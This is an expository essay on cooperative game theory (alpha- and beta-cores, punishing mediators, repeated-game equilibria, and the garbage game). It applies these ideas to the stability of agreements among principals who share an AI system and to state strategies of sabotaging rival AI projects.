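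The condition x₃ ≥ 1 disappears if principals 1 and 2 can destroy principal 3's AI. Principal 3 is then guaranteed nothing if it leaves, just as when it had no AI, and the core returns to 8/9 under alpha, 7/9 under beta and 5/9 without interference from principal 3. If each side can destroy the other's AI, every split is stable, as it would be if nobody could build anything outside the shared AI.

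### Building and interfering

In every variant of the example, being able to build an AI outside the agreement shrinks the core, and being able to interfere with such an AI enlarges it. If nobody could build a rival, all splits would be stable. The pair's ability to build one reduces the core to 5/9 of the splits, and principal 3's own AI reduces it further, to a line segment. Interference by either the pair or principal 3 restores splits that the other would otherwise block.

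The first of the general argument's two steps concerns what a coalition can secure. For games with side payments, Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2003) show in *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate* that removing one of a coalition's own strategies never raises the total it can secure, and removing one of the outsiders' strategies never lowers it. So a new way to build can never hurt the coalition, and a new way to interfere can never help it. Without side payments, the same follows from the definitions of alpha and beta, because a new strategy for the coalition gives it another possible guarantee or reply, while a new strategy for the outsiders is another one the coalition has to withstand.

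*A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form* (Bhattacharya, 2022) uses antimonotonicity, a property Keiding introduced in 1986. Suppose every group smaller than the whole can secure the same lists of payoffs as before, or only some of them, while the options of the whole group stay the same. Every agreement in the old core then stays in the core, because a group that could not block it before cannot block it with the same or fewer options. Other agreements may join the core. Bhattacharya proves that the core is the only solution that satisfies antimonotonicity and four other properties.

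Antimonotonicity requires the whole group's options to stay the same, but in practice they may change. For example, a better training method could make both the rival and the shared AI more valuable. If both doubled in value, the core without interference would still contain 5/9 of the possible splits. The core shrinks if the rival gains proportionally more than the shared AI, and grows if the rival gains proportionally less.

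The interference in the example threatens those who leave, and so protects the agreement. Bludov and Musin study threats against agreements themselves. In their model, an agreement is unstable if some coalition can do better by leaving, or can threaten or veto the agreement. Threats and vetoes add ways to upset an agreement and remove none, so they can shrink the core but not enlarge it. In one of their examples, three players can earn nothing alone or together, and the only stable outcome is 0 for everyone. If player 3 can also threaten any agreement that gives players 1 and 2 less than 1 between them, no agreement is stable, because there is nothing to give players 1 and 2. A principal who can sabotage the shared AI while it is still shared may have this kind of power.

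A larger core is not necessarily better, because the prospect of interference can make an agreement stable even when a group would gladly leave if the others let it go. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses a stricter core than the alpha-core because its author regards the threats that alpha allows as undesirable. Also, neither the alpha-core nor the beta-core depends on whether principal 3, who gets 0 either way, would choose to interfere.

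The added agreements also favour whoever can interfere. Principal 3, which has no AI of its own after a split, can keep at most 1 if it cannot interfere, 2 if it can choose between a and b, and all 3 if it can destroy the rival. Its average share over all stable splits rises from 0.47 without interference to 0.71 under beta, 0.83 under alpha and 1 with destruction. But very unequal splits can be stable even when nobody can interfere. For example, (3, 0, 0) is then in the core, because principal 2 cannot leave without principal 1 and principal 3 has no AI to use alone.

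Outsiders can also protect an unequal agreement without damaging anything, by luring away a member of the group that wants to leave. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) gives an example with three children playing catch. A child alone gets 0. Child 1 and either of the others can get up to 2 each by playing together, while children 2 and 3 can get up to 3 each. All three can share 6, with at most 4 for any one child. At first child 2 dominates the game, and the payoffs are (1, 4, 1). Children 1 and 3 could block this by leaving together for 2 each.

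Whether they do so depends on how they negotiate. Platt uses a procedure that Roger Lagunoff proposed in 1994, in which each child in turn makes one proposal that everyone can hear. A group forms only if all its members propose the same thing, and any child left out plays alone. If child 1 proposes leaving with child 3, child 2 would drop from 4 to 0, and so offers child 3 a two-player game worth 3 to each of them. Child 3 accepts, and child 1 is left with nothing. Child 1 can foresee this and doesn't propose leaving, so (1, 4, 1) persists even though it lies outside the core.

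Lagunoff claimed that only core agreements would persist under his procedure, but Platt's example disproves this. Using the core means assuming that a group that can do better will leave, without considering what outsiders might do to prevent the group from forming. When the split is (0.8, 0.8, 1.4), principal 3 could use the same tactic by offering principal 1 a share of 1.2 just as the pair is about to leave. This is more than the 1 that principal 1 expects from an equal division of the rival.

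Some proposals for how states could keep AI development under control depend openly on interference. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes how states could disable a rival's AI project. Insiders could tamper with the model or its training data, hackers could quietly degrade its training, and in dire circumstances a state could turn to open hostilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites this strategy as one of two recent outlines of how threats to sabotage or destroy data centres might sustain cooperation on AI between the United States and China. These states do not share an AI, but the threat works as principal 3's does, by lowering what a state can expect from going its own way.

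Defences against sabotage therefore have the same effect on stability as a new ability to build. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions. If a group of states could afford this, it could gain more by leaving an agreement, and fewer agreements would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a regime based on the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. If principal 3 could not find or reach the rival, principals 1 and 2 could secure the full 2, and principal 3 could keep no more than 1 of the shared AI's value.

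## A mediator that punishes those who leave

Interference protects an agreement only if the outsiders respond when a group leaves. They might hesitate, quarrel among themselves, or decide that responding would harm them too much. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to settle the response in advance. Their mediator is a reliable party that acts in a game for any player who authorizes it. It cannot force anyone to sign up, and a player who stays out can still choose any of the original actions. But the mediator commits beforehand to what it will do for those who sign up, which can depend on who has signed up.

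In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz illustrate the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so without a mediator both defect.

A mediator offers to cooperate for both players if both sign, and to defect for a player who signs alone. If both sign, each gets 4. A player who refuses while the other signs gets at most 1, because the mediator then defects for the signer. A player who signs alone gets the same payoff as from defecting, so signing is never worse than refusing.

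This mediator cannot impose fines, force payments or forbid actions. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz exclude these powers on purpose. A mediator with the power to impose unlimited fines could make any outcome stable, but few real situations have such a mediator.

A shared AI could fill this role, although this is an interpretation and not part of the theory. The principals would give the AI control of certain resources, such as networks or data centres, and agree on how it should use them if somebody left. In the example with three principals, principal 3 would hand over the network, and the AI would follow a rule fixed in advance to slow one of the connections to the rival. At least the part of the AI that carries out the rule would have to keep running after somebody left.

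### What the mediator knows

In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia apply mediators to elections. They start from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie. They ask whether the threat of punishment could keep voters honest.

Their first example has three voters and five candidates, and uses the Borda rule, under which a ballot gives 4 points to the voter's first choice, 3 to the second, and so on down to 0. These are the voters' true preferences:

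| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | d |
| 3 | b | a | c |
| 2 | c | c | b |
| 1 | d | d | a |
| 0 | e | e | e |

If everyone votes honestly, b wins with 9 points and a comes second with 8. Voter 1 prefers a and can make it win by submitting the ballot a, e, c, d, b, which lowers b's score by three points.

A mediator can prevent this by casting the ballot e, d, c, b, a for both other voters if voter 1 refuses to sign. Those two ballots give e 8 points. Voter 1 can add at most 4 points to any candidate, which would bring a to only 4 and b to only 6. The winner must then be c, d or e, and voter 1 likes all of these less than b. Voter 1 therefore does best to sign and let the mediator cast an honest ballot. Carrying out the threat may hurt voters 2 and 3 as well, since e is everybody's last choice.

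To make this threat, the mediator needs to know only that voter 1 has left, not how voter 1 will vote. Peleg and Procaccia call a mediator with only this knowledge a simple mediator. An informed mediator also sees what the leavers do before it acts. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz had already compared mediators by the information available to them. A router, for example, sees the messages that pass through it, including those from users who have not asked it to choose their route.

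Voters may leave alone or in groups. To deter a group from leaving, the mediator only has to ensure that at least one member would not gain, because that member then has no reason to join in. An outcome is a mediated equilibrium if the mediator can do this for every group that might leave. The equilibrium is called simple or informed, depending on what the mediator knows.

### What a coalition can force in a vote

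An election produces a winner instead of a list of payoffs, so a coalition secures a set B of candidates from which the winner must come. The coalition is alpha-effective for B if a single choice of ballots keeps the winner in B however the outsiders vote. It is beta-effective for B if it can respond to any ballots the outsiders cast with ballots that keep the winner in B.

An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, all the sets of candidates for which it is effective. Every voting rule has one such function for alpha and one for beta. A coalition blocks a winner x if it is effective for some set B and all its members prefer every candidate in B to x. Voters do not randomise here, so alpha and beta can differ even with only two voters, as in Apt's matching game.

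An effectivity function records only what a coalition's actions can force. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, show what this can leave out. Two robots control a warehouse gate. The first can open it, close it, or leave the decision to the second. If a fault makes the gate close whenever the first robot delegates, the alpha-effectivity function stays the same, because the first robot can still force either result and the second still cannot force anything alone. We therefore cannot use the function to check whether delegation works, which we would want to know before relying on a mediator.

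### Which outcomes a mediator can uphold

Peleg and Procaccia prove in Lemma 3.2 that an informed mediator can uphold exactly the outcomes in the alpha-core, and a simple mediator can uphold exactly those in the beta-core.

To prove the result for an informed mediator, suppose that it cannot uphold x. Then some coalition T has a joint action that leaves all its members better off than at x, however the remaining players respond. Let B be the set of outcomes still possible after this action. T can force the outcome into B, and all its members prefer every outcome in B to x, so T blocks x in the alpha sense. Conversely, if T blocks x in the alpha sense, it has a joint action that leaves all its members better off than at x whatever the others do. The mediator then cannot uphold x, because even after seeing this action it has no response that would punish T.

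A simple mediator must commit to its response to T's departure before T acts. If the mediator cannot uphold x, then for every response it could commit to, T has an action that leaves all its members better off than at x. Let B now be the set of outcomes that every member of T prefers to x. Whatever the remaining players do, T has a reply that puts the outcome in B, so T is beta-effective for B and blocks x in the beta sense. Conversely, if T blocks x in the beta sense, it has such a reply to any response the mediator could commit to, so the mediator cannot uphold x.

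If all the players leave together, nobody remains to punish them. Either mediator can therefore uphold x only if no other outcome is better for everybody.

A mediator has no more power than the players who stay with it. In another example from Peleg and Procaccia, five voters choose among four candidates, and the candidate with the most first places wins. Their true rankings are:

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
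|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | d |
| b | c | b | c |
| c | d | d | b |
| d | a | a | a |

With honest ballots, *a* wins with two votes. But any three voters are a majority, so voters 3, 4 and 5, who all like *a* least, can elect *b* by voting for it together. Voters 1 and 2 cannot stop this, even if an informed mediator acts for them. If only one or two voters leave, those who stay still have a majority and can elect whichever candidate a leaver likes least.

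The mediator could uphold b instead. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer b to a, voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to c, and everyone except voter 5 prefers it to d. So no group of three or more would agree to replace b with another candidate.

### When alpha and beta agree

A coalition S is beta-effective for a set of candidates B if, whatever ballots the outsiders choose, S has a reply that puts the winner in B. This is true exactly when the outsiders are not alpha-effective for the candidates outside B, meaning that they have no ballots that keep the winner out of B whatever S does.

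Alpha and beta therefore agree exactly when, for every coalition S and every B, either S can force the winner into B or the outsiders can force the winner out of it. Peleg and Procaccia call this condition maximality. If it fails for some S and B, then S is beta-effective for B because the outsiders can't force the winner out of B, but not alpha-effective because S can't force the winner into B. The five-voter election satisfies maximality, since one side always has at least three votes.

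An election with two voters and three candidates shows how such a rule can keep voters honest. The rule eliminates the candidate voter 1 ranks last, then whichever of the remaining two voter 2 ranks lower. Each voter can block any one candidate, and together they can elect any of the three. So if a voter cannot guarantee that the winner comes from a set of candidates B, then B contains only one candidate, whom the other voter can block.

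Suppose voter 1's true ranking is b, a, c and voter 2's is a, b, c. With honest ballots, c goes out first, then b, and a wins. Voter 1 could get b elected by falsely ranking a last, since voter 2's honest ballot would then remove c. A simple mediator can prevent this by ranking b last on voter 2's behalf if voter 1 leaves. Then b cannot win, so voter 1 can do no better than a. Peleg and Procaccia prove that a simple mediator can keep voters honest under a family of elimination rules like this one, with any number of voters.

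A slightly artificial voting rule shows how far alpha and beta can differ. Each voter names a number from 0 to 2, and the remainder when the total is divided by 3 picks one of three candidates, so whoever names a number last chooses the winner. Every voter alone can therefore get any candidate elected under beta, while no coalition smaller than the whole electorate can force anything under alpha.

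An informed mediator could therefore uphold any winner unless everybody preferred the same other candidate, while a simple mediator could uphold only a candidate who was everybody's first choice. Peleg and Procaccia use a similar device, in which numbers determine the choice among acceptable candidates, to build a voting rule that needs an informed mediator.

When players move in turn and see every earlier move, the alpha and beta definitions agree. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) contains a theorem that every finite game of this kind is "tight", which is another name for maximality. This means that if one side wants the outcome to fall in a given set and the other wants it to fall outside, one of them always has a winning plan. So if a breakaway group and the outsiders act in a known order and in full view, and the game includes that order, either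 definition gives the same result, but the choice matters when moves are simultaneous or hidden.

### Who can observe whom

Lemma 3.2 suggests a practical way to choose between the definitions. Alpha fits when the outsiders see the rival AI's design before they respond, so they can aim their interference at the member the design leaves exposed. Beta fits when the outsiders have to commit first and the breakaway group can observe their commitment. For example, a shared AI might have a published rule specifying which connection it will slow if certain principals leave.

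A simple mediator must publish its rule to deter anyone from leaving, but a breakaway group can then design its AI around that rule. A simple mediator therefore cannot uphold the split (0.8, 0.8, 1.4) from the three-principal example.

An informed mediator may need to see more than the finished design. Aumann lets players randomise, unlike Peleg and Procaccia. In his game with 1 added to every payoff, a mediator might see which row the pair has chosen and then pick a column by a published rule. If it answers row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2, the pair can toss a coin to choose the row. The payoffs are then (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability, so each member expects 1, the same as under beta.

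The pair can do equally well against any other published rule. Row 1 always gives player 1 at least 1, and row 2 always gives player 1 at most 1, so some mixture of the rows gives player 1 exactly 1 on average. The pair's payoffs total 2, so player 2 also gets 1 on average. To hold the pair to its alpha payoffs, the mediator has to know the odds with which the pair chose its row. Inspecting a rival AI would not be enough if its builders had chosen randomly between two designs and were willing to stick with the result.

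If neither side can observe the other, a cautious group considering leaving would use alpha, while cautious outsiders who wanted to keep the group in would use beta.

Both kinds of mediator also need to know the players' preferences to tell what would count as a punishment. Peleg and Procaccia assume that everyone's preferences are known. They defend this assumption for small committees that talk before they vote, and point out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem makes it too. The assumption is harder to defend for companies or states that share an AI, because a principal that expects punishment has a reason to hide what it fears most.

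### Experiments with mediators

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple mediators by trial and error, together with the agents who could sign up to them. In a prisoner's dilemma without a mediator, the agents learned to cooperate less than 1% of the time. With a mediator trained only to maximise the total reward of those who signed, both agents signed about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both had signed, and about 1% when only one had. It learned this threat without being programmed to make it, because defecting is the best it can do for an agent who signs alone.

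The same goal worked less well with three agents. Each agent had one unit to keep or put into a common pot, which the game doubled and shared equally among all three. If everyone contributed, each gained 1. If only two signed, the mediator still contributed for both, because this earned them 1/3 each. The third agent then gained 4/3 by staying out, so it had no reason to sign.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained another mediator with the added requirement that no agent should do better by staying out. When only two agents signed, this mediator contributed for them about 77% of the time. In theory the best figure is 75%, which makes the third agent indifferent between signing and staying out. Contributing 75% of the time instead of always also lowers the pair's own gain from 1/3 to 1/4 each. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.89 with three agents and from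 0.005 to 0.83 with ten.

More recently, language models have designed the mediators. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to defect. Each player proposed a mediator, the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning one. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average was 0.695 with a mediator and 0.072 without one. When the researchers simulated a population that gradually switched to the more successful models, the average with a mediator rose to 1.

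Delegating was an equilibrium under only 80% to 89% of the proposed designs in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, and averaged only 0.243. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by delegating if nobody else does.

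*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents vote on a mediator for their trades. The instructions to the agents point out that a mediator that cancels a trade when only one side delegates to it prevents exploitation, but may discourage agents from using it.

These results concern agents who leave one at a time. Ivanov and colleagues left group departures to future work because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents. Tewolde and colleagues likewise judged the proposed mediators by whether a single player could gain by not delegating. A mediator could pass that test and still fail to uphold an outcome in either core. In the five-voter election, for example, a mediator can deter any voter from leaving alone, but it can't deter voters 3, 4 and 5 from leaving together.

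## Agreements renewed without end

A mediator can commit the outsiders in advance to punishing a group that leaves. Companies that renew their agreement every year may not need a mediator, since they can respond to a departure in later years. Aumann favoured beta because of this kind of repetition. In a single round, a group that gains by deviating keeps the gain. If more rounds follow, its members may hold back for fear of retaliation. They can ignore that fear only if they can keep doing better than the agreement however the others retaliate. Aumann asked whether alpha or beta correctly describes when a group can do this.

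### Strong equilibrium and the supergame

To answer the question, he treated the whole sequence of rounds as one large game, the supergame. In it, the original game is repeated infinitely many times, and everyone can see what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy in the supergame specifies what to do after every possible history, and a player's payoff is their average payoff per round over the long run.

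A combination of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. A Nash equilibrium requires this only of single players. In the supergame, outsiders' strategies can include punishments, so outsiders can respond to a deviation without changing their strategies.

Aumann showed that the beta-core payoffs of a finite game are exactly the strong equilibrium payoffs of its supergame. He proved most of this in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted by World Scientific in 2025). In 1961 he added that the payoffs he had studied there form the beta-core.

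Because average payoffs may never converge, Aumann had to define what it means for a coalition to gain, and he gave two definitions. The stricter one requires that every member's average be certain to stay above its old level by a fixed margin from some round onwards. The looser one requires only some chance that the averages exceed their old levels by a fixed margin infinitely often. Both definitions give the same set of payoffs.

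### Why the theorem holds

Sorin sketches both halves of the proof in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*. Suppose first that x is in the beta-core. The players agree on a joint strategy that gives them x and repeat it every round. If a coalition S deviates, the other players switch permanently to a joint strategy that leaves S no reply better than x for all its members. Such a strategy exists because S cannot block x in the beta sense.

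The outsiders draw their actions afresh each round, so S learns nothing useful from earlier draws. Varying its replies doesn't help S either, because the payoff lists it can reach against the punishment form a convex set, so any average of those lists is also in the set. At least one member of S therefore ends up with no lasting gain. Whatever S gained before the punishment began has no effect on the average over infinitely many rounds.

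In the example with three principals, principal 3 can protect the split (1.2, 0.5, 1.3) by slowing principal 1's connection every year after a departure.

Suppose that x is not in the beta-core. Then some coalition S can answer any joint strategy of the outsiders with a reply that gives every member of S more than x gives them. From the outsiders' supergame strategies and the history so far, S can work out the probabilities of their next actions and choose such a reply. It can do this in every round, however the outsiders change their punishment, so all its members average more than x gives them.

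The record of past play is enough for the coalition, so it doesn't need to know the outsiders' strategies. Sorin reports a result by Jean-François Mertens that, in the supergame, a coalition can secure under either alpha or beta exactly what it can secure under beta in a single round.

Aumann's matrix with 1 added to every payoff shows how this works. The pair plays row 1 whenever its members have received equal totals, and row 2 whenever player 1 is ahead. Row 1 either keeps the totals equal or puts player 1 two units ahead, and row 2 either keeps that lead or erases it. The gap never exceeds two units, and the pair receives two units in total each round, so both members' averages approach 1. Player 3 cannot prevent this even if they learn the rule.

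An agreement on (0.8, 0.8, 1.4) would therefore not survive yearly renewal if principals 1 and 2 could commit to leaving for good. They could choose each year's design by the same rule and average 1 each.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska (2017), in *Dynamical systems associated to the β-core in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. A single round has no strong equilibrium, because a player who cooperates can always gain by defecting, and two players who defect can both gain by switching to cooperation together.

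The supergame has many strong equilibria. Each player can secure 1 by defecting, and the other can hold them to 1 by defecting as well. The beta-core therefore consists of the payoffs that give each player at least 1 and leave no way for both to gain. These payoffs form two line segments, one from (1, 2.5) to (2, 2) and the other from (2, 2) to (2.5, 1). With only two players, the alpha-core is the same.

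The players can reach the points other than (2, 2) by varying what they do from round to round. To reach (1.5, 2.25), both cooperate in three rounds out of every four, and only player 1 cooperates in the fourth. If either breaks the pattern, the other defects for ever.

Varying play in this way can replace a lottery. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), Aumann describes a game in which player 1 can end play at once with payoffs (2, 1), or let player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). Player 2 can give each player 3 on average by tossing a coin or by announcing a plan to alternate. Aumann proves that when players move in turn and see all earlier moves, they can reach every strong equilibrium payoff of the supergame without randomising.

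His general construction assumes everyone knows the full history. Plaskacz and Zwierzchowska show that in the prisoner's dilemma, running averages are enough to reach an equilibrium. Each player picks a target on the two segments, excluding the far ends, and uses the averages to decide when to cooperate. If both pick the same target, their averages converge to it from any starting point, and neither can gain by deviating alone.

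If the players instead pick different targets, each better for the player who picked it, their average payoffs end up close to (1, 1), as if both had always defected. So even though repetition makes many agreements stable, the players still have to settle on the same one.

### When a breakaway group cannot bind itself

Strong equilibrium assumes that a departing coalition can adopt any joint plan for all future rounds and that its members will keep to it. Moreno and Wooders (1996) describe the objection that strong equilibrium is too demanding, because an agreement must withstand even deviations that would themselves break down. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, allow coalitions to make only temporary agreements.

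In their model, a plan specifies a default outcome for each period, which can depend on everything that happened before. A coalition can block the default and choose another outcome within its power, but only for that period. Everyone sees which coalition blocked and what it chose. Players weight the current period by 1 − δ and the whole future by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient players. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history, no coalition can block in a way that benefits all its members once they take the future into account.

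Ali and Liu illustrate this with Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each gets 3 from sharing with her favourite, 2 from sharing with the other and 1 from being alone. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol, and Carol's is Ann. No pairing is stable in a single month. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other.

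Now suppose the plan is for Ann and Bella to share every month, but for Ann and Carol to share from the following month if Bella ever moves in with Carol. By moving, Bella would get 3 once and 1 afterwards. This is no better than her current 2 if

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Carol would gain from the whole sequence of events, but she cannot share with Bella unless Bella agrees. The same kind of threat protects the new pairing. If Ann left Carol for Bella, Bella and Carol would share from the next month, and Ann would be alone.

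The answer is different under strong equilibrium, because Bella and Carol could commit to sharing for good. That would give them 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, and Ann could not stop them. The only payoffs in the beta-core are (2, 2, 2), which the three can reach by giving each pair a third of the months. In Ali and Liu's model, Bella knows that Carol would rather live with Ann and that a promise to stay would not bind her.

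Their first theorem generalises the example. Suppose no two players have payoffs that always rise and fall in proportion to each other. Then sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit them to if that player acted alone. Much the same is true when only individuals can deviate, so deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals.

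Like a mediator, the plan needs to deter only one member of each coalition, whom Ali and Liu call the scapegoat. After a block, the players punish the scapegoat as if that member had acted alone, and do not punish the others. Patient players can sustain the same payoffs in a variant of the model that requires a block to withstand further blocks by some of its own members.

This method fails if a coalition's interests are perfectly aligned. Suppose two players each get 1 if they coordinate and 0 otherwise, and let w be the lowest payoff that any equilibrium gives them. By coordinating now they would get at least (1 − δ) + δw, so w ≥ (1 − δ) + δw, which means w = 1. But if their payoffs differ even slightly for one of the outcomes where they fail to coordinate, some equilibria hold patient players close to 0.

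For the same reason, a punishment that hurts everyone equally doesn't work. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who are supposed to defect forever would both gain by cooperating for a round. They need a punishment that leaves one player better off than the other, so that the better-off player has no reason to end it early.

The first theorem implies that the three principals, if patient enough, can sustain any split that gives each of them more than 0. One such split is (0.1, 0.1, 2.8), although principal 3 can keep at most 2 in the beta-core. For example, if principals 1 and 2 left for a year, the plan could be for everyone to return to the shared AI and for principal 1 to get almost nothing from then on. Principal 1 would rather stay with the rival, but cannot count on principal 2 to stay too.

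### Open and secret payments

In a single round, principals 1 and 2 can protect themselves by paying each other. Ali and Liu find that in their repeated model, payments help a breakaway group only if they are secret. When everyone can see a payment, the plan can specify whom to punish based on it.

In their example, a firm buys 10 units of a good each period, each worth $1 to it, and either of two suppliers could provide all 10 at no cost. In the core of a single period, the firm keeps the whole $10 because it can threaten to deal with only one supplier. Suppose instead that δ = 2/3 and a plan gives the firm $4 and each supplier $3. The firm and supplier 1 could exclude supplier 2 and divide the $10 between themselves.

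When payments are public, the plan can deter every such division. If the firm takes 4 or more, all three return to the core for good. Supplier 1 then gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, which is worth only 2. If the firm takes less than 4, the plan continues unchanged, so the firm loses money.

With secret payments, supplier 2 cannot tell whether the firm or supplier 1 has gained. If any departure leads back to the core, the firm can give supplier 1 the whole 10 now, which is worth 3.3 to the supplier, and collect 10 in every later period, which is worth 6.7 to the firm. Both do better than under the plan. Ali and Liu prove that no other plan solves this problem. The firm and each supplier must get 10 between them, so the firm again keeps everything.

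More generally, a coalition that can make secret payments can count on at least the total it could get by replying after the outsiders had fixed their actions. This is the order of moves in beta, so secret payments restore the limit that applies in the beta-core with side payments. Principals 1 and 2 could count on a total of 2, and principal 3 could keep no more than 1.

Ali and Liu find a similar contrast in a labour market model. If wages are public, patient firms could together hold wages down to almost nothing, or workers could together claim nearly all of the surplus. If wages are private, only outcomes in the core of a single period can last.

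### How well a shared AI fits

These models best fit an AI that the principals agree to share again each year, for instance by renewing their contributions of computing power. A principal could then withdraw for a year and return the next.

The others also have to notice the withdrawal. Sorin points out that when there are more than two players, they have to trace a deviation to the right player, and everyone who is to carry out the punishment has to know about it. Principals who secretly trained a rival while still contributing to the shared AI would avoid punishment until the others found out.

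The theory also assumes that players are patient. In Aumann's supergame, no finite number of rounds affects the average, so neither temporary gains nor temporary punishments change a player's payoff. This makes it easier to find punishments that the punishers are willing to carry out. Ariel Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980) shows that requiring such willingness leaves the strong equilibrium payoffs unchanged when only averages count and coalitions cannot randomise jointly. The requirement can matter under the overtaking criterion, a way of comparing payoffs that also counts temporary gains.

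Patience depends partly on how long the agreement is likely to last. If the principals care equally about every year, but each year has a 10% chance of being the last, they should act as if δ were 0.9. In Ali and Liu's model, principals 1 and 2 can always get 1 each by leaving for a year, since they can choose their design to suit principal 3's planned interference. Nobody can push either of them below 0 afterwards, so leaving is worth at least 1 − δ a year to each of them on average. The split (0.1, 0.1, 2.8) can therefore last only if 1 − δ is at most 0.1. If rapid technical change gave the agreement more than a 10% chance of ending each year, no plan could protect that split. For (0.8, 0.8, 1.4), the limit is 80%.

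Cooperation is harder to sustain when the final year is known, because nobody can punish a departure after it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Sorin notes that people in experiments cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. He also shows that players who ignore small enough gains can cooperate until shortly before the end of a long game.

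The hardest assumption to satisfy is that a departure leaves everyone's later options unchanged. If principals 1 and 2 leave with a copy of the shared model, or if their rival soon becomes permanently better, they may never need to return, in which case the threat of worse terms on their return would not deter them. Principal 3 can still threaten to slow a connection, but only while the rival depends on its network. After that, future rounds no longer discourage leaving, and the agreement is only as stable as it would be in a single round.

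A rival AI could also affect whether the members of a breakaway group can hold one another to their agreement. If either principal could take the rival and leave a year later, the other would be in Bella's position. But they might build an AI that neither can control or copy alone, with a fixed rule to favour whichever has received less so far. The pair would then have the long-run commitment that strong equilibrium assumes, and principal 3 could keep no more than 2 of the shared AI's value, however patient everyone was.

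## The garbage game, and when stable agreements exist

Some groups can't reach a stable agreement, because whatever they agree on, some coalition would do better by leaving. Shapley and Shubik (1969) gave an example, now known as the garbage game, in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*. Each of n players has one bag of garbage and must dump it in somebody's yard, possibly their own. Each bag lowers the payoff of the yard's owner by 1.

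Suppose first that the players can make side payments. If a coalition of s players leaves, its members dump all their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump their n − s bags on the coalition. The coalition's total is therefore

v(S) = −(n − s).

All n players together have no outsiders to dump on, so v(N) = −n.

With three or more players, the core is empty. Under any agreement the losses add up to n, so the player who loses least loses at most 1, and the other n − 1 players together lose at least n − 1. If those players left together, they would lose only 1 in total, from the single bag of the player they left behind. Since n − 1 is more than 1, they can leave and share the gain so that each is better off. With only two players, n − 1 equals 1, so the argument fails, and (−1, −1) is stable because either player would still lose 1 after leaving.

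By the same argument, a disposal plant that only the whole group can run could make an agreement stable only if it cut the total cost from n to n/(n − 1) or less. Three players would have to cut it from 3 to 1.5, and ten players from 10 to about 1.1.

### Without side payments

The next example has three players who cannot pay each other. If players 1 and 2 leave, they dump both their bags on player 3, who dumps a bag on one of them. The pair ends up with (−1, 0) or (0, −1), depending on which yard player 3 chooses. Neither member can count on more than −1, so the pair can guarantee only (−1, −1).

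The pair can secure no more under beta. Player 3 might dump its bag in player 1's yard, and the pair cannot then move it, so player 1 can secure no more than −1. The same goes for player 2.

The agreement (−1, −1, −1) is therefore in both cores. No pair can secure more than −1 for either member, and a player who leaves alone might get two bags. The three players cannot all gain, because someone must receive each bag.

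Compensation within the pair would destroy this stability. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree that whoever gets player 3's bag will receive 0.5 from the other. Each then bears 0.5 instead of 1, wherever the bag lands. Without compensation, each stays because he might be the one who gets the bag. Payments within the pair made the core smaller in the example with the rival AI, and here they make it empty if every pair can use them.

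A way to keep garbage out would also help players who leave. Nakayama considers a version of the game in which a coalition can do this by giving up some of its payoff. If any two of our three players could protect their yards by giving up less than 1 unit of payoff each, and a single player could not, they could block (−1, −1, −1) without either compensating the other.

*Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads* (Abe) studies the game without side payments when players have different amounts of garbage and can divide it between yards. The alpha-core and the beta-core are always the same in this game. For an agreement to be stable, every coalition smaller than the whole group must have at least one member who now receives no more garbage than the outsiders own in total, since that member would have no reason to leave.

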